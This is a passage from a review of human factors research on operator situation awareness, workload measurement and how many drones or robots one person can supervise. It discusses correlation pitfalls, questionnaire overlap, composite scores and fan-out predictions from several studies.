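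The 0.29 also excludes 139 tests that Bakdash and colleagues counted in 14 papers. The original researchers had either left these tests out or described them only as not significant, so including them would probably lower the mean. Researchers may also leave whole studies unpublished when they find nothing. The critique did not search for more papers because its purpose was to compare two ways of analysing the same ones. The later meta-analysis did search systematically, and its mean of 0.26 is close to the 0.29.

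A more recent meta-analysis by Yuan and colleagues, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 265 effect sizes from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024. It describes SA as "moderately positively associated" with task performance, which sounds more positive than the earlier estimate but may be consistent with it. Correlations of around 0.3 are commonly called moderate, and Bakdash and colleagues also describe their averages as approximately medium or lower. Only some of the 265 effects concern performance, because the meta-analysis also examined seven factors that might influence SA. Of these, the type of task had the strongest association with SA. The two meta-analyses cover overlapping years and probably share some studies, so they are not fully independent evidence.

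### Why a real effect can look weak

A low correlation does not prove that SA has little effect on performance. Suppose that knowing about threats really does help the operator keep her drones safe. The correlation could still be low for several reasons, starting with the measures. If an operator would get quite different SA scores on two similar missions, her score on one of them is a poor guide to her usual awareness. The same is true of her performance. A standard formula estimates how much this reduces a correlation:

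observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of SA measure × reliability of performance measure)

Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.27. That is close to the average in the meta-analyses, but it does not show that the true correlation is 0.5. Moens and colleagues found little evidence about the consistency of most SA tools, so researchers usually do not know what reliabilities to put into the formula. If they assume low enough values, they can estimate a strong true correlation from a weak observed one.

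Irrelevant questions weaken the correlation further. Suppose an SA test has ten questions, and only two of them concern facts that affect whether the operator loses a drone. If the answers to the ten questions vary equally and independently, the correlation between her total score and her losses will be √(2/10), or about 45 per cent, of the correlation for the two relevant questions alone, so a correlation of 0.5 would fall to 0.22. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the relevant questions before the experiment and reporting the scores on them separately.

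Operators also have to act on what they know. A beginner may know that the harbour drone is in danger but take so long to draw a new route that an expert who notices the threat ten seconds later would reroute the drone first. Luck matters too, because an operator who never sees a threat loses nothing if the drone happens to turn away. In a mission with only two or three threats, one lucky turn can change the result a lot.

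Automation can compensate for an operator's lapses, as it may have done in the lunar route-planning study. If software reroutes every threatened drone by itself, an operator who doesn't know about the threats may score as well as one who does, until the software fails.

The relationship between SA and performance may also be nonlinear. An operator who knows about none of the threats will probably lose drones, but one who knows about most of them may lose very few, so learning about the last one or two might help little. In a group of well-trained operators who know about nearly every threat, SA scores would vary too little to correlate strongly with performance, even if poor SA would be disastrous.

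For all these reasons, the average correlation could understate the effect of SA, but it could also overstate it. Some people may be better at both answering questions and supervising drones because they are more experienced or more motivated. Good performance can also improve SA, since an operator who has dealt with every threat has time to study the map. In both cases, SA and performance would correlate even if raising SA did not improve performance.

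An experiment can help separate cause from correlation. Researchers could randomly assign operators to a map that highlights threatened routes or to an ordinary map, then measure SA and drone losses. If the highlighted map improves SA but doesn't reduce losses, better awareness of those routes was not enough to improve performance in that task. If it does both, it is less clear whether better SA reduced the losses, because the map might also have saved time or reduced workload.

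### Between people and within one person

A researcher can compare different operators, to see whether people with higher workload do worse than people with lower workload, or compare several missions by one operator, to see whether she does worse when her own workload is higher. The two comparisons can give opposite answers, as in this invented example of three operators who each fly three missions.

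| Operator | Workload ratings | Vans found | Average workload | Average vans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 40, 50 | 8, 7, 6 | 40 | 7 |
| B | 50, 60, 70 | 11, 10, 9 | 60 | 10 |
| C | 70, 80, 90 | 14, 13, 12 | 80 | 13 |

Each operator finds fewer vans as her workload rises, so the correlation within each person is −1. But the operators with the highest average workload find the most vans, perhaps because they try harder, so the correlation across operators' averages is +1. If a researcher pools all nine missions and ignores who flew them, the correlation is about +0.71. This doesn't mean that making operators busier would help them find more vans.

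The correlation across people is relevant to selecting operators, but deciding when to help an operator depends on the correlation within one person over time. Software that takes a drone away when workload gets too high therefore has to be based on the correlation within one person, which a study with one workload score per person cannot measure.

Bakdash and colleagues found ten SA papers that treated repeated measurements of the same people as if each came from a different person. One had 10 participants but reported a correlation as though it had 54. This error usually makes a result look more certain than it is. It also hides whether the correlation came from differences between people or from changes in each person over time. To separate them, a researcher can correlate people's average SA with their average performance, then correlate how far each person's SA and performance on each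 mission were above or below their own averages.

Timing also matters within a mission, because an operator's SA at minute 10 may affect whether she loses a drone at minute 11 but not whether she lost one at minute 5. Averaging her answers over half an hour and comparing the average with her final score discards this information. A more direct test would pair each answer with the next decision that depends on it. For example, if she fails to name the harbour drone as threatened during a freeze, researchers could check whether she reroutes it in time once the mission resumes. They would need many pairs from each operator, and some missions without questions to check whether the question itself made her look at the drone.

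## Are workload and situation awareness separate, and can they be merged into one score?

Workload and situation awareness (SA) are hard to separate because both depend on attention. In *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, Adams and Pew argue that maintaining SA uses mental resources that the operator's other tasks also need. While the drone operator searches an image for a van, she is not updating her knowledge of the map. If the images arrive faster, her workload rises and her SA may fall.

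Workload and SA can also rise together. An operator who checks all four routes every twenty seconds works harder than one who waits for alarms, but she knows more about where the drones are heading. If the map draws threatened routes in red, she can know just as much with fewer checks. High or low workload can therefore occur with good or poor SA, and each combination calls for a different response.

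| Workload | SA | The operator | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | She checks every route between images and knows which drone is in danger, but has no time to spare | Fewer drones |
| High | Low | Three threats appear together, and while she deals with one, the harbour drone flies into another | Software that reroutes drones |
| Low | High | The mission is quiet, and she knows which drone will need her next | No change |
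| Low | Low | The drones have run themselves for an hour, and she has not noticed that one is off course | More active work with the map |

In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) studied people who controlled unmanned vehicles in an inspection task for space station operations. Overall, SA fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose. The researchers measured workload with ratings and with a secondary task. SA correlated with only one of these measures for half of the participants and with neither for 30 per cent, which leaves about a fifth for whom it correlated with both. Noisy measurements could explain some of this variation, but a designer cannot infer an individual operator's SA from her workload.

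### A vest that warns of hazards

Touch might give operators information without adding to their visual load. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 students and research staff, who monitored a simulated driverless car and drone. About ten seconds into each trial, up to three other vehicles or drones converged on the one they were monitoring. Hazards could come from eight positions around the car, or 14 positions at three heights around the drone.

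Participants used camera views alone, a vibrating vest with the screens off, or both. The position of a vibration on the vest showed where a hazard was coming from. When participants felt ready, they pressed a key and reported the number, location and order of the hazards. They then completed SART (the self-rating questionnaire for SA) and NASA-TLX. The table gives the average scores.

| Platform | Interface | SART score | Workload |
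|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Screens | 21.28 | 4.74 |
| Car | Vest | 23.69 | 4.64 |
| Car | Both | 25.45 | 4.81 |
| Drone | Screens | 15.98 | 5.44 |
| Drone | Vest | 21.52 | 5.53 |
| Drone | Both | 21.52 | 5.79 |

Monitoring the drone lowered SART scores and raised workload, both significantly. Adding the vest, or replacing the screens with it, raised SART scores without significantly changing workload. Wang and colleagues conclude that touch cues can improve SA without adding mental workload. But with only 18 people, the study could easily have missed a small increase, and average workload was slightly higher with the vest and screens together than with screens alone.

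The car and drone conditions also differed in more than the type of vehicle. The drone had more possible hazard positions, and the vest used a harder code for it, with vibrations on the back for direction and on the front for height. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these effects.

### How much of the link is built in?

SART subtracts demand when calculating the SA score, so some of the link between workload and SA scores is built into the questionnaire. Wang and colleagues used a version with three questions about demand, four about supply and three about understanding. Their component averages show how much each component contributed to the changes in the total score.

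| Change | SART total | From demand | From supply | From understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to drone | −3.8 | −4.6 | +2.6 | −1.8 |
| Screens to vest | +4.0 | +2.3 | +0.3 | +1.4 |
| Screens to both | +4.9 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +2.5 |

Understanding fell when participants monitored the drone, but the higher demand ratings alone would have lowered the total score by more than it actually fell. Without the demand questions, the drone would have scored slightly higher than the car.

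More than half of the vest's advantage over the screens also came from lower demand ratings. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were not significantly higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone, but they were with both together, which is better evidence that touch cues helped them understand the situation. With the screens off, participants felt at most three one-second vibrations, so they may have rated the situation as simpler because they perceived less of it.

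Wang and colleagues analysed only self-rated outcomes. Comparing participants' hazard reports with the hazards' actual positions would show whether the vest improved what participants knew or only how they felt about the task.

Workload also correlated with SART demand in all six conditions, with coefficients from 0.55 to 0.90. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence of a stable link between SA and workload. A simpler explanation is that the two questionnaires measure similar things. The SART demand items cover how unstable, complex and variable the situation was, and NASA-TLX includes mental demand and time pressure. A correlation between workload and understanding would be better evidence of a link, but the analysis covered only demand. The evidence for stability is also weak, because with 18 people a correlation of 0.55 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

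Demand ratings had a similar effect in *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, a flight simulator study in which pilots with little flying experience flew with and without a second task. Their average SART score fell from 21.5 to 18.0 with the second task. Rated demand rose by 4.4 points and supply by 1.6, while understanding did not change significantly. A researcher who saw only the total might conclude that the second task had made the pilots much less aware.

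Some of the link between workload and SA seems to extend beyond ratings. *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* split 30 people into groups with higher and lower NASA-TLX scores. The higher-workload group had lower SART scores and also did worse on a comprehension task with right and wrong answers. Workload may have reduced their comprehension, or less skilled people may have both found the task harder and understood less.

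### Which questions belong together?

Factor analysis groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, so it can test how far the questionnaires overlap. In *Investigating the validity of subjective workload rating (NASA TLX)*, cited by Wang and colleagues, Braarud (2021) analysed ratings from licensed control room operators. SART demand and supply fell into the same group as mental demand, time pressure and effort from NASA-TLX, while SART understanding formed a separate group.

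Other data from the nuclear industry partly conflict with this. *Revisiting the Brief Nuclear Usability Measure* (Kovesdi, 2024) describes an earlier analysis, using a related method, in which demand again grouped with workload but supply grouped with understanding. Supply may be ambiguous because it includes questions about concentration. An operator who reports concentrating hard could be describing how much effort the task took or how closely she was following it.

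Both analyses group demand with workload, so a researcher who wants to know whether workload affects SA should not use the SART total. SART's understanding ratings are a better choice, and SAGAT scores are better still.

Kovesdi's short survey for nuclear operators measures workload and SA separately, with one question for each. In a trial with ten licensed operators, answers to the workload items in the longer questionnaires were fairly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha = 0.79), but answers to the SA items were much less so (0.48). Ten people are too few to settle how the questions should be grouped.

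### Are they only folk models?

Some critics think the problem lies in the constructs themselves. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that human factors researchers are prone to using everyday ideas about the mind as if they were scientific explanations. Their main example is complacency, the idea that people stop checking automation because they trust it too much. They make three criticisms of such ideas:

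- They replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into things that researchers can measure. "She missed the threat because she was complacent" does not tell anyone how often she looked at the map.
- No observation can prove them wrong.
- People apply them to situations they were never meant to explain.

Dekker and Hollnagel propose focusing less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. For the drone operator, this could mean recording how often she checks each route and how soon she changes a dangerous one.

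Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, defend all three constructs in their title. Citing a large body of experiments, they argue that the constructs are distinct from performance and can be measured through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, and that claims about them can be proved wrong. They also object that Dekker and Woods (2002) caricatured their four-stage model of automation as "abracadabra".

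The critics have a good case that people sometimes use SA circularly to explain accidents. For example, an investigator might infer that an operator lost SA from the fact that her drone flew into a threat, then cite the loss of SA as the reason it did. Dekker (2015) returns to this circularity in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, and John Flach had warned about it years earlier.

A SAGAT test avoids the circular reasoning because it records what the operator knows before anything goes wrong, so its result can contradict a prediction. In the lunar route-planning study, people with more automation planned better routes but answered fewer awareness questions correctly. That could not have happened if SA were just another name for performance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens are therefore right that SA can be distinct and testable, but only if researchers choose a measure in advance.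 Otherwise, with 38 SA tools available, they could blame the tool whenever a prediction failed.

De Winter is more pragmatic in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, judging constructs by what their measures predict. Dekker replies that this almost reduces constructs to mathematics, which has to be consistent but need not represent anything in the world. His objection matters most when someone uses SA to explain an accident. But for a designer choosing between two displays, SAGAT scores are useful if low scores reliably predict lost drones, whether or not "awareness" is a single thing in the operator's mind.

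Measuring both workload and SA can also help diagnose problems. High workload with good SA suggests giving the operator fewer drones, while low workload with poor SA suggests giving her more to do. Her performance alone might not distinguish these cases, because she could lose a drone in either.

### Two control stations with the same total

Merging workload and SA into one score discards the information needed to tell which one is the problem. Suppose researchers test two control stations. They score spare capacity as 100 minus the average workload rating, and SA as the percentage of questions that operators answer correctly. Station A scores 80 for spare capacity and 60 for SA, and station B scores 50 and 90. Both average 70, but operators at station A need a clearer map, while those at station B need a lighter workload.

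The choice of formula also decides which station wins.

| Scoring rule | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 70 | 70 |
| 60% SA, 40% spare capacity | 68 | 74 |
| 40% SA, 60% spare capacity | 72 | 66 |
| Equal weights, SA corrected for guessing | 50 | 65 |

The last row rescales the SA scores on the assumption that each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get half of them right. A score of 50 per cent correct becomes 0 and 100 per cent stays at 100, so 60 per cent becomes 20 and 90 per cent becomes 80. Station B now wins by 15 points, although the weights and the operators' answers are the same.

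An average also lets a good result on one measure offset an unacceptable result on the other. If a station's operators reported no workload but answered only 40 per cent of the questions correctly, which is worse than guessing, the station would still score 70.

Using existing questionnaires does not avoid these problems. SART and NASA-TLX are composites themselves, and adding them together would count demand twice.

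### When one score is useful

Composite scores are most useful when someone has to make a single choice, such as an agency that can buy only one of five control stations. Without a total score, the selection committee's members will still weigh workload against SA in their heads, perhaps each differently. A published formula at least lets others challenge the weights. The agency could first reject any station that fails a minimum standard for workload or SA, then rank the rest and check whether the winner changes under other reasonable weights.

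In *Categorization of Select Cockpit Performance Evaluation Techniques*, Brighton and Klaus (2023) want a single measure for comparing cockpit designs early, when changes are still easy to make. They argue that separate scores can hide how parts of a cockpit affect one another, as when a comfortable seat is hard to get out of. They found no existing measure that covers a whole cockpit. Their review cites the view that no single metric can define whether a cockpit is acceptable. These positions are compatible, because a single score can help rank acceptable designs without determining which designs are acceptable.

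Software that helps operators during a mission also has to turn several measurements into a decision, such as whether to take a drone away. Using a single score for workload and situation awareness is risky here, because a busy operator who knows what is happening could score the same as a bored one who has lost track. Taking a drone away from the bored operator would leave her with even less to do. With separate estimates, the software could reduce the busy operator's workload and direct the bored operator's attention to the map, if the estimates were accurate enough for individuals.

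In *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, Hora de Carvalho (2024) proposes a broader solution called Δ-EVAL. It would assess the user interface and the automation behind it in a single benchmark, using mathematically defined metrics, and is modelled on the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Hora de Carvalho criticises an earlier framework for listing SA and trust without specifying how to measure them.

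One proposed metric, Δ-EVAL, considers how many automated systems are running and how the interface represents them. Hora de Carvalho believes that such a benchmark could have revealed the communication problem behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a faulty sensor led an automated program to push the aircraft's nose down. That claim is made in hindsight, and Δ-EVAL is still hypothetical. Counting the systems on a display also doesn't measure whether the operator understands them. A drone station that shows the status of every automated function could score well even if its operator struggles to find the threat warning among all the indicators.

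## How many platforms can one person supervise, and which metrics predict it?

The designer of a drone station has to decide how many drones to give each operator. Fan-out is the number of similar platforms that one operator can supervise effectively. The direct way to find it is to keep adding drones until the results stop improving. But if fan-out probably lies between 4 and 12, an experimenter has to test many people with each number of drones in that range, and Olsen and Wood (2004) note in *Fan-out* that a realistic task takes from 20 minutes to several hours. To avoid this much testing, researchers have tried to predict fan-out from times they can measure while keeping the number of drones fixed.

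### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone can work without the operator before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long she needs to understand the drone's situation, decide what to do and give the instruction. Suppose a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, she has time to serve 60/15 = 4 other drones, so she can handle five in total:

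FO = NT/IT + 1 = 60/15 + 1 = 5

Olsen and Goodrich reach the same result using robot attention demand, the share of the operator's time that one drone takes up. Here it is 15/(15 + 60), or 20 per cent, which leaves 80 per cent as free time. Fan-out is 1 divided by robot attention demand, or 1/0.2 = 5.

The formula assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. It also treats neglect time as a fixed property of the drone, although neglect time depends on where the drone is working and what level of effectiveness is acceptable. A drone's effectiveness usually declines gradually after the operator turns away, so a stricter standard gives a shorter neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich argue that enlarging the search area makes no difference if the spacing between obstacles stays the same, but that placing obstacles closer together shortens neglect time.

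How long people leave a robot alone also depends on how much they trust it. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time without an operator, by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it made progress. These times were much longer than people actually left robots alone. Users redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, and they gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it with harder ones.

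Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their formula is FO = AT/IT. It is closely related to the first one, because

AT = O × IT + NT,

where O is the share of the interaction during which the robot keeps working. If a drone flies on usefully while the operator instructs it, O is 1, activity time is 75 seconds and fan-out is 5. If it hovers until she has finished, O is 0 and fan-out is 4. She still serves five drones in turn, but on average only four of them are making progress.

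### Three kinds of waiting

When two drones need the operator at once, one of them has to wait. A later version of the formula adds the average wait time (WT) to the interaction time. If each drone waits 15 seconds per cycle, the estimate falls from 5 to 3:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1 = 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3

Crandall and Cummings distinguish three reasons a drone may wait. It may wait during an interaction, for example by hovering over the car park while the operator studies its image. It may wait in a queue, because the operator knows it has finished its job but she is still busy with another drone. Or it may wait because she has not noticed that it needs her.

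The last kind of waiting brings situation awareness (SA) into a model of performance. Suppose 10 of the 15 seconds pass because the operator hasn't noticed that a drone needs attention. An alert that removed this delay would cut the wait to 5 seconds and raise the estimate to 60/20 + 1 = 4. A quicker way of drawing routes that saved 5 seconds per interaction would raise it only to 60/25 + 1 = 3.4. A designer could therefore compare improvements in awareness with improvements in the controls, but only if the experimenter can tell why each drone was waiting, which is often hard.

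The formula underestimates how many drones one operator can supervise because it counts some of her time twice. While one drone waits, she is serving another, and the formula already counts that time as interaction time. Wait time also depends on how many drones she already has, because a longer queue means longer waits.

### Twelve people in a maze

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested four ways of predicting fan-out on the maze mission described earlier. The 12 participants worked with two, four, six and eight robots in varying order, then repeated their first two team sizes. Nobody had a map of the maze at the start, so the robots built and shared one as they explored. Participants could see six objects at first, and two more appeared every minute.

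Teams of two robots collected just under eight objects on average. The average rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off at only about three objects more. Teams of four collected significantly fewer objects than teams of eight, but the difference between teams of four and six was marginal (p = 0.057), so exactly where the gains stopped is uncertain.

The object count understates how much the larger teams accomplished, because every object was worth one point no matter how far a robot had to travel for it. Small and large teams both collected the objects near the exits, but the large teams also retrieved more from deep in the maze.

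Teams of six and eight also lost more robots. Participants sent in too many near the end, misjudged how fast the robots moved, and underestimated how long it took to find a city. Crandall and Cummings weighed objects against losses and put the best team size at four to six. That range depends on the scoring rule. If each lost robot had taken ten points off the score instead of one, the best team would probably have been smaller.

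The table gives the average times in seconds. The last row, calculated from the others, is the share of the session the participant spent interacting with a robot.

| | 2 robots | 4 robots | 6 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction time | 18.2 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| Neglect time | 22.3 | 36.6 | 44.7 | 52.2 |
| Wait time | 8.7 | 26.9 | 45.0 | 67.6 |
| Participant busy | 74% | 84% | 90% | 93% |

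Neglect time more than doubled when the team grew from two robots to eight, although the robots were identical. With two robots, participants had time to keep changing the robots' goals and routes. With eight, they sent robots on longer trips and left them alone until they arrived. Even so, each robot in a team of eight spent half its time waiting.

In Crandall and Cummings's maze study, interaction time fell slightly as team size grew. Olsen and Wood had expected it to rise, because an operator with more robots has more to monitor and more situations to recall. The maze result is weak evidence against this, since Crandall and Cummings estimated interaction time from clicks and other mouse activity, which can miss time spent thinking.

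They also estimated how often participants chose the right robot to deal with next. This measures attention allocation, which belongs to human behaviour, one of the five metric classes. They simulated how different choices would have affected the result and compared the best choices with what participants did. Participants made the right choice less often as the team grew. With teams of eight robots, they had less time for each robot and also spent more of their time on the wrong one.

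### Four predictions

The simplest of the four methods counts how many robots are active on average. Two others are the neglect-time formula and a version of it that includes wait times.

The remaining method comes from Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, and uses performance as well as time. For each possible neglect time, it works out a robot's average performance over a whole cycle:

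average performance = (IT × performance while attended + NT × performance while neglected)/(IT + NT)

The method then searches for the combination of times that gives the team the highest total performance, while keeping each robot's neglect time long enough for the operator to serve all the others. Fan-out is the team size at which total performance stops rising.

The table compares the predictions from each team size with the observed range of four to six. The first three rows are calculated from the average times above.

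| Method | From 2 robots | From 4 robots | From 6 robots | From 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| NT/IT + 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| NT/(IT + WT) + 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Performance-based | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

None of the methods predicted the observed range consistently. Counting active robots works only if the operator has more robots than she can use, because a team of two can never have more than two active. The neglect-time formula has a similar problem, because participants with few robots interrupted them often, which shortened their neglect times. Both methods came close to the observed range only when Crandall and Cummings measured large teams, but much of the reason for having a formula was to avoid testing large teams.

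Predictions that included wait times were the steadiest, but they were far too low. They favored one or two robots per person, when people did best with four to six. Crandall and Cummings suggest the predictions were steady because neglect time and wait time rose together and offset each other, and they recommend checking whether this happens in other tasks.

The performance-based method was perhaps the closest on average, although its estimate was 5 from one team size and 3 from the rest. It also assumes that performance stays level after peaking, but scores in the maze seemed to fall with more than six robots.

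### Simulating the operator's choices

A robot that needs attention every 60 seconds on average might need it after 20 seconds or after 100, so several robots can need help at once and some must wait. A formula that uses only the average cannot represent this queue. Crandall and Cummings therefore built a simulation. They used data from one team size to model how well a robot performs while the operator attends to it and while she ignores it, how she chooses the next robot, and how long she takes to choose.

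The simulation moves from event to event. A robot reaches its goal and waits, and the simulated operator picks a robot, spends some time on it, then picks another, until the eight minutes are over. Crandall and Cummings changed the number of robots and averaged 10,000 results, which let them predict how many objects a team would collect and how many robots it would lose, for team sizes they had not used to build the model.

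The predictions followed the observed trends but were slightly pessimistic on both counts. Using data from two-robot teams, the model predicted how many objects teams of that size would collect to within the standard error of the actual average. This is a useful check, but predicting results for a new team size is harder. The predictions became less accurate as the simulated team size moved further from the measured one, and those based on two-robot teams were the least accurate.

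A model built from two-robot sessions can mispredict performance with eight robots, partly because people behave differently with larger teams. The model assumes that an operator will still adjust routes often and usually pick the right robot, but real participants with eight robots left them alone for longer and chose less well. Crandall and Cummings suggest measuring behaviour at several team sizes to see how it changes. A designer considering six drones would probably learn more from testing four and eight than from testing two.

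The simulation is still the most promising of these tools, because it includes attention allocation and predicts results that a designer cares about. But the evidence comes from 12 people working with robots that always had exact data on their own positions. Crandall and Cummings say the numbers do not carry over to real robots, although the approach might.

### How busy is too busy?

Under the basic fan-out formula, the operator reaches her limit when she has no time left. With the original neglect time of 60 seconds and interaction time of 15 seconds, five drones take up all of her time in each 75-second cycle. Utilisation, the share of mission time she spends servicing platforms or events, measures how close she is to that limit. Three drones would keep her busy for 45 of every 75 seconds, a utilisation of 60 per cent.

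A common rule of thumb, associated with research by Cummings and colleagues, is that performance starts to suffer when an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. If drones seldom have to wait, the rule multiplies the basic fan-out by 0.7. This would lower the operator's limit from 5 to 3.5, so she should get three drones. The slack is useful because threats arrive at uneven intervals, and an operator who is always busy has no time to deal with several that arrive close together.

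The maze study gives little support to 70 per cent utilisation as a general limit. Participants were busy 74 per cent of the time with only two robots, and 84 to 90 per cent of the time with the four to six that produced the best results. Some of this work was optional, such as rerouting a robot that would have arrived anyway. An operator who fills her spare time with small improvements can have high utilisation and still be able to drop those tasks in an emergency. The threshold is therefore more likely to be useful where the system sets the pace, for example when images arrive at a fixed rate and each needs an answer.

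Utilisation also measures only how long an operator is busy, not how demanding the work is. Fifteen seconds of clicking on waypoints counts the same as fifteen seconds of searching a blurred image for a van. If the software records only clicks, an operator who is anxiously watching a drone approach a threat counts as idle. Utilisation is easy to calculate throughout a mission and can show when an operator is running out of time, but measuring mental workload still requires one of the methods described earlier.

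### One commander and a hundred vehicles

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a swarm much larger than the teams in the maze and answers its title question with an emphatic yes. The evidence comes from an exercise that the military research agency DARPA ran at a US Army urban training site in November 2021. A commander in a virtual reality headset supervised small drones and ground robots from a room with no view of them. The vehicles searched the site for printed tags that stood for hostile people, explosives and pieces of intelligence.

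Some of the hundred vehicles were simulated. On the main days of data collection, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles and added at least 30 simulated ones, which the commander controlled in the same way. In one shift the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, at least 12 of which were simulated, since only 91 real ones were available.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and the noise in the room. About 3 per cent of the estimates (377 of 12,181) crossed the threshold for overload. These occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and the longest continuous period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

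That spell came after the team had switched to 30 simulated vehicles, while the communications network kept failing and the commander was trying to get instructions through. Later in the same shift, the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, but the estimates mostly stayed in the normal range.

Demands from other people also seem to have added to the commander's workload. On the day official visitors watched, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible for the first 35 minutes, and stepped in early when vehicles blocked one another. About 16 per cent of the workload estimates in that period showed overload, compared with 5 per cent afterwards.

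A commander could handle so many vehicles because she gave most instructions to groups. She picked a task, such as inspecting the outside of a building, and software chose suitable vehicles nearby and planned their routes. On the visitors' day, the opening plan contained eight such tasks for the whole swarm. Adams told Oregon State University that commanders select a play and make small adjustments, like a quarterback in American football. In terms of fan-out, the commander was supervising a few groups, each able to run for minutes without her.

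The advantage disappeared when commanders had to choose vehicles one by one. One called this "not only tedious, but error prone". The other felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose. This commander once had to pick simulated drones out of a launch area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

There are many workload estimates, but they come from only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and worked on it for years. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues took visual workload from an existing model of one person supervising one aircraft. This is a serious gap, because visual load is probably a large part of supervising a swarm. Stress also seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload. The 3 per cent figure could therefore be too low or too high.

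Adams and colleagues report that commanders completed missions, and the exercise is good evidence that a trained person can deploy about a hundred vehicles with this kind of software. They did not compare mission results across planned swarm sizes, so we cannot tell whether the same person would have done better with fifty. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how a second team at the exercise tried to have one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

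### Five, ten and fifteen drones

A more recent experiment did vary the size of the fleet. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones that were inspecting five buildings in seven-minute missions. The pilots wore a mixed reality headset that showed the site as a three-dimensional model. The drones flew themselves, but pilots had to relaunch them after charging, take over when the GPS signal failed and redirect them to improve coverage.

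Before the main study, Xu and colleagues used the activity-time formula to predict fan-out. In early trials, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds. This gives 263/24.8 = 10.6 drones. They treat this as an upper bound because real drones would have delayed signals and poorer video. They regard 5 to 10 drones as the practical range.

The table shows the average results. Total waypoints is the number per drone multiplied by fleet size. Awareness scores come from SAGAT questions and range from 0 to 1, and workload ratings range from 1 to 10.

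| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Total waypoints | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of mission progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload rating | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The apparent limit depends on which metric the designer uses. Total output was still rising at 15 drones, but awareness of the drones' status had fallen sharply at 10. A designer who wanted to finish the inspection quickly might choose 15, while one worried about a drone hitting a building might choose 5. One pilot said that five would be comfortable in the real world, ten would be "pushing it", and 15 was only for a simulator.

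The drop in output per drone at 15 drones suggests an overloaded operator, and Xu and colleagues connect it with the limits of supervision. The drones may also have been running out of work, since a fleet of 15 covered about 90 per cent of the site's 532 waypoints. Olsen and Goodrich use the term task saturation for when so little work is left that another robot cannot add much, however capable the operator is. Testing on a larger site would help to separate the two explanations.

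Pilots also changed what they did as the fleet grew. With five drones, one pilot rerouted drones to finish the smaller buildings first. With larger fleets, the same pilot concentrated on keeping the drones safe and left the rest to the autopilot. At the rates in the early trials, 15 drones would have needed about 40 per cent more attention than one person has. Pilots could still complete the mission because much of that attention was optional.

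These differences are only suggestive because the study had six pilots and no significance tests. The number of GPS failures also grew with the fleet, and more stopped drones are harder to track, so part of the fall in awareness scores may reflect harder questions. But the study illustrates why a fan-out formula should be a starting point for choosing which fleet sizes to test, which is how Xu and colleagues used it.

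### Why no single number exists

The results of four to six robots, 5 to 10 drones and a swarm of 100 are compatible because the operators were doing different jobs. In the maze, people directed each robot separately and found a city on a map for every object. The swarm commanders gave one instruction to many vehicles and did not have to search video images. If they had needed to check each tag on camera, as the drone operator checks for a van, their interaction time would have risen with every tag. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would add to the workload.

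The number of platforms one person can supervise can also change within a mission. A network failure shortens neglect time for every vehicle, so an operator who was comfortable with 100 may struggle with 30. Recent changes in swarm size may also affect her, as in the experiments by Hunt and colleagues. If a station gives an operator as many drones as she can handle in normal conditions, she will have too many when something goes wrong.

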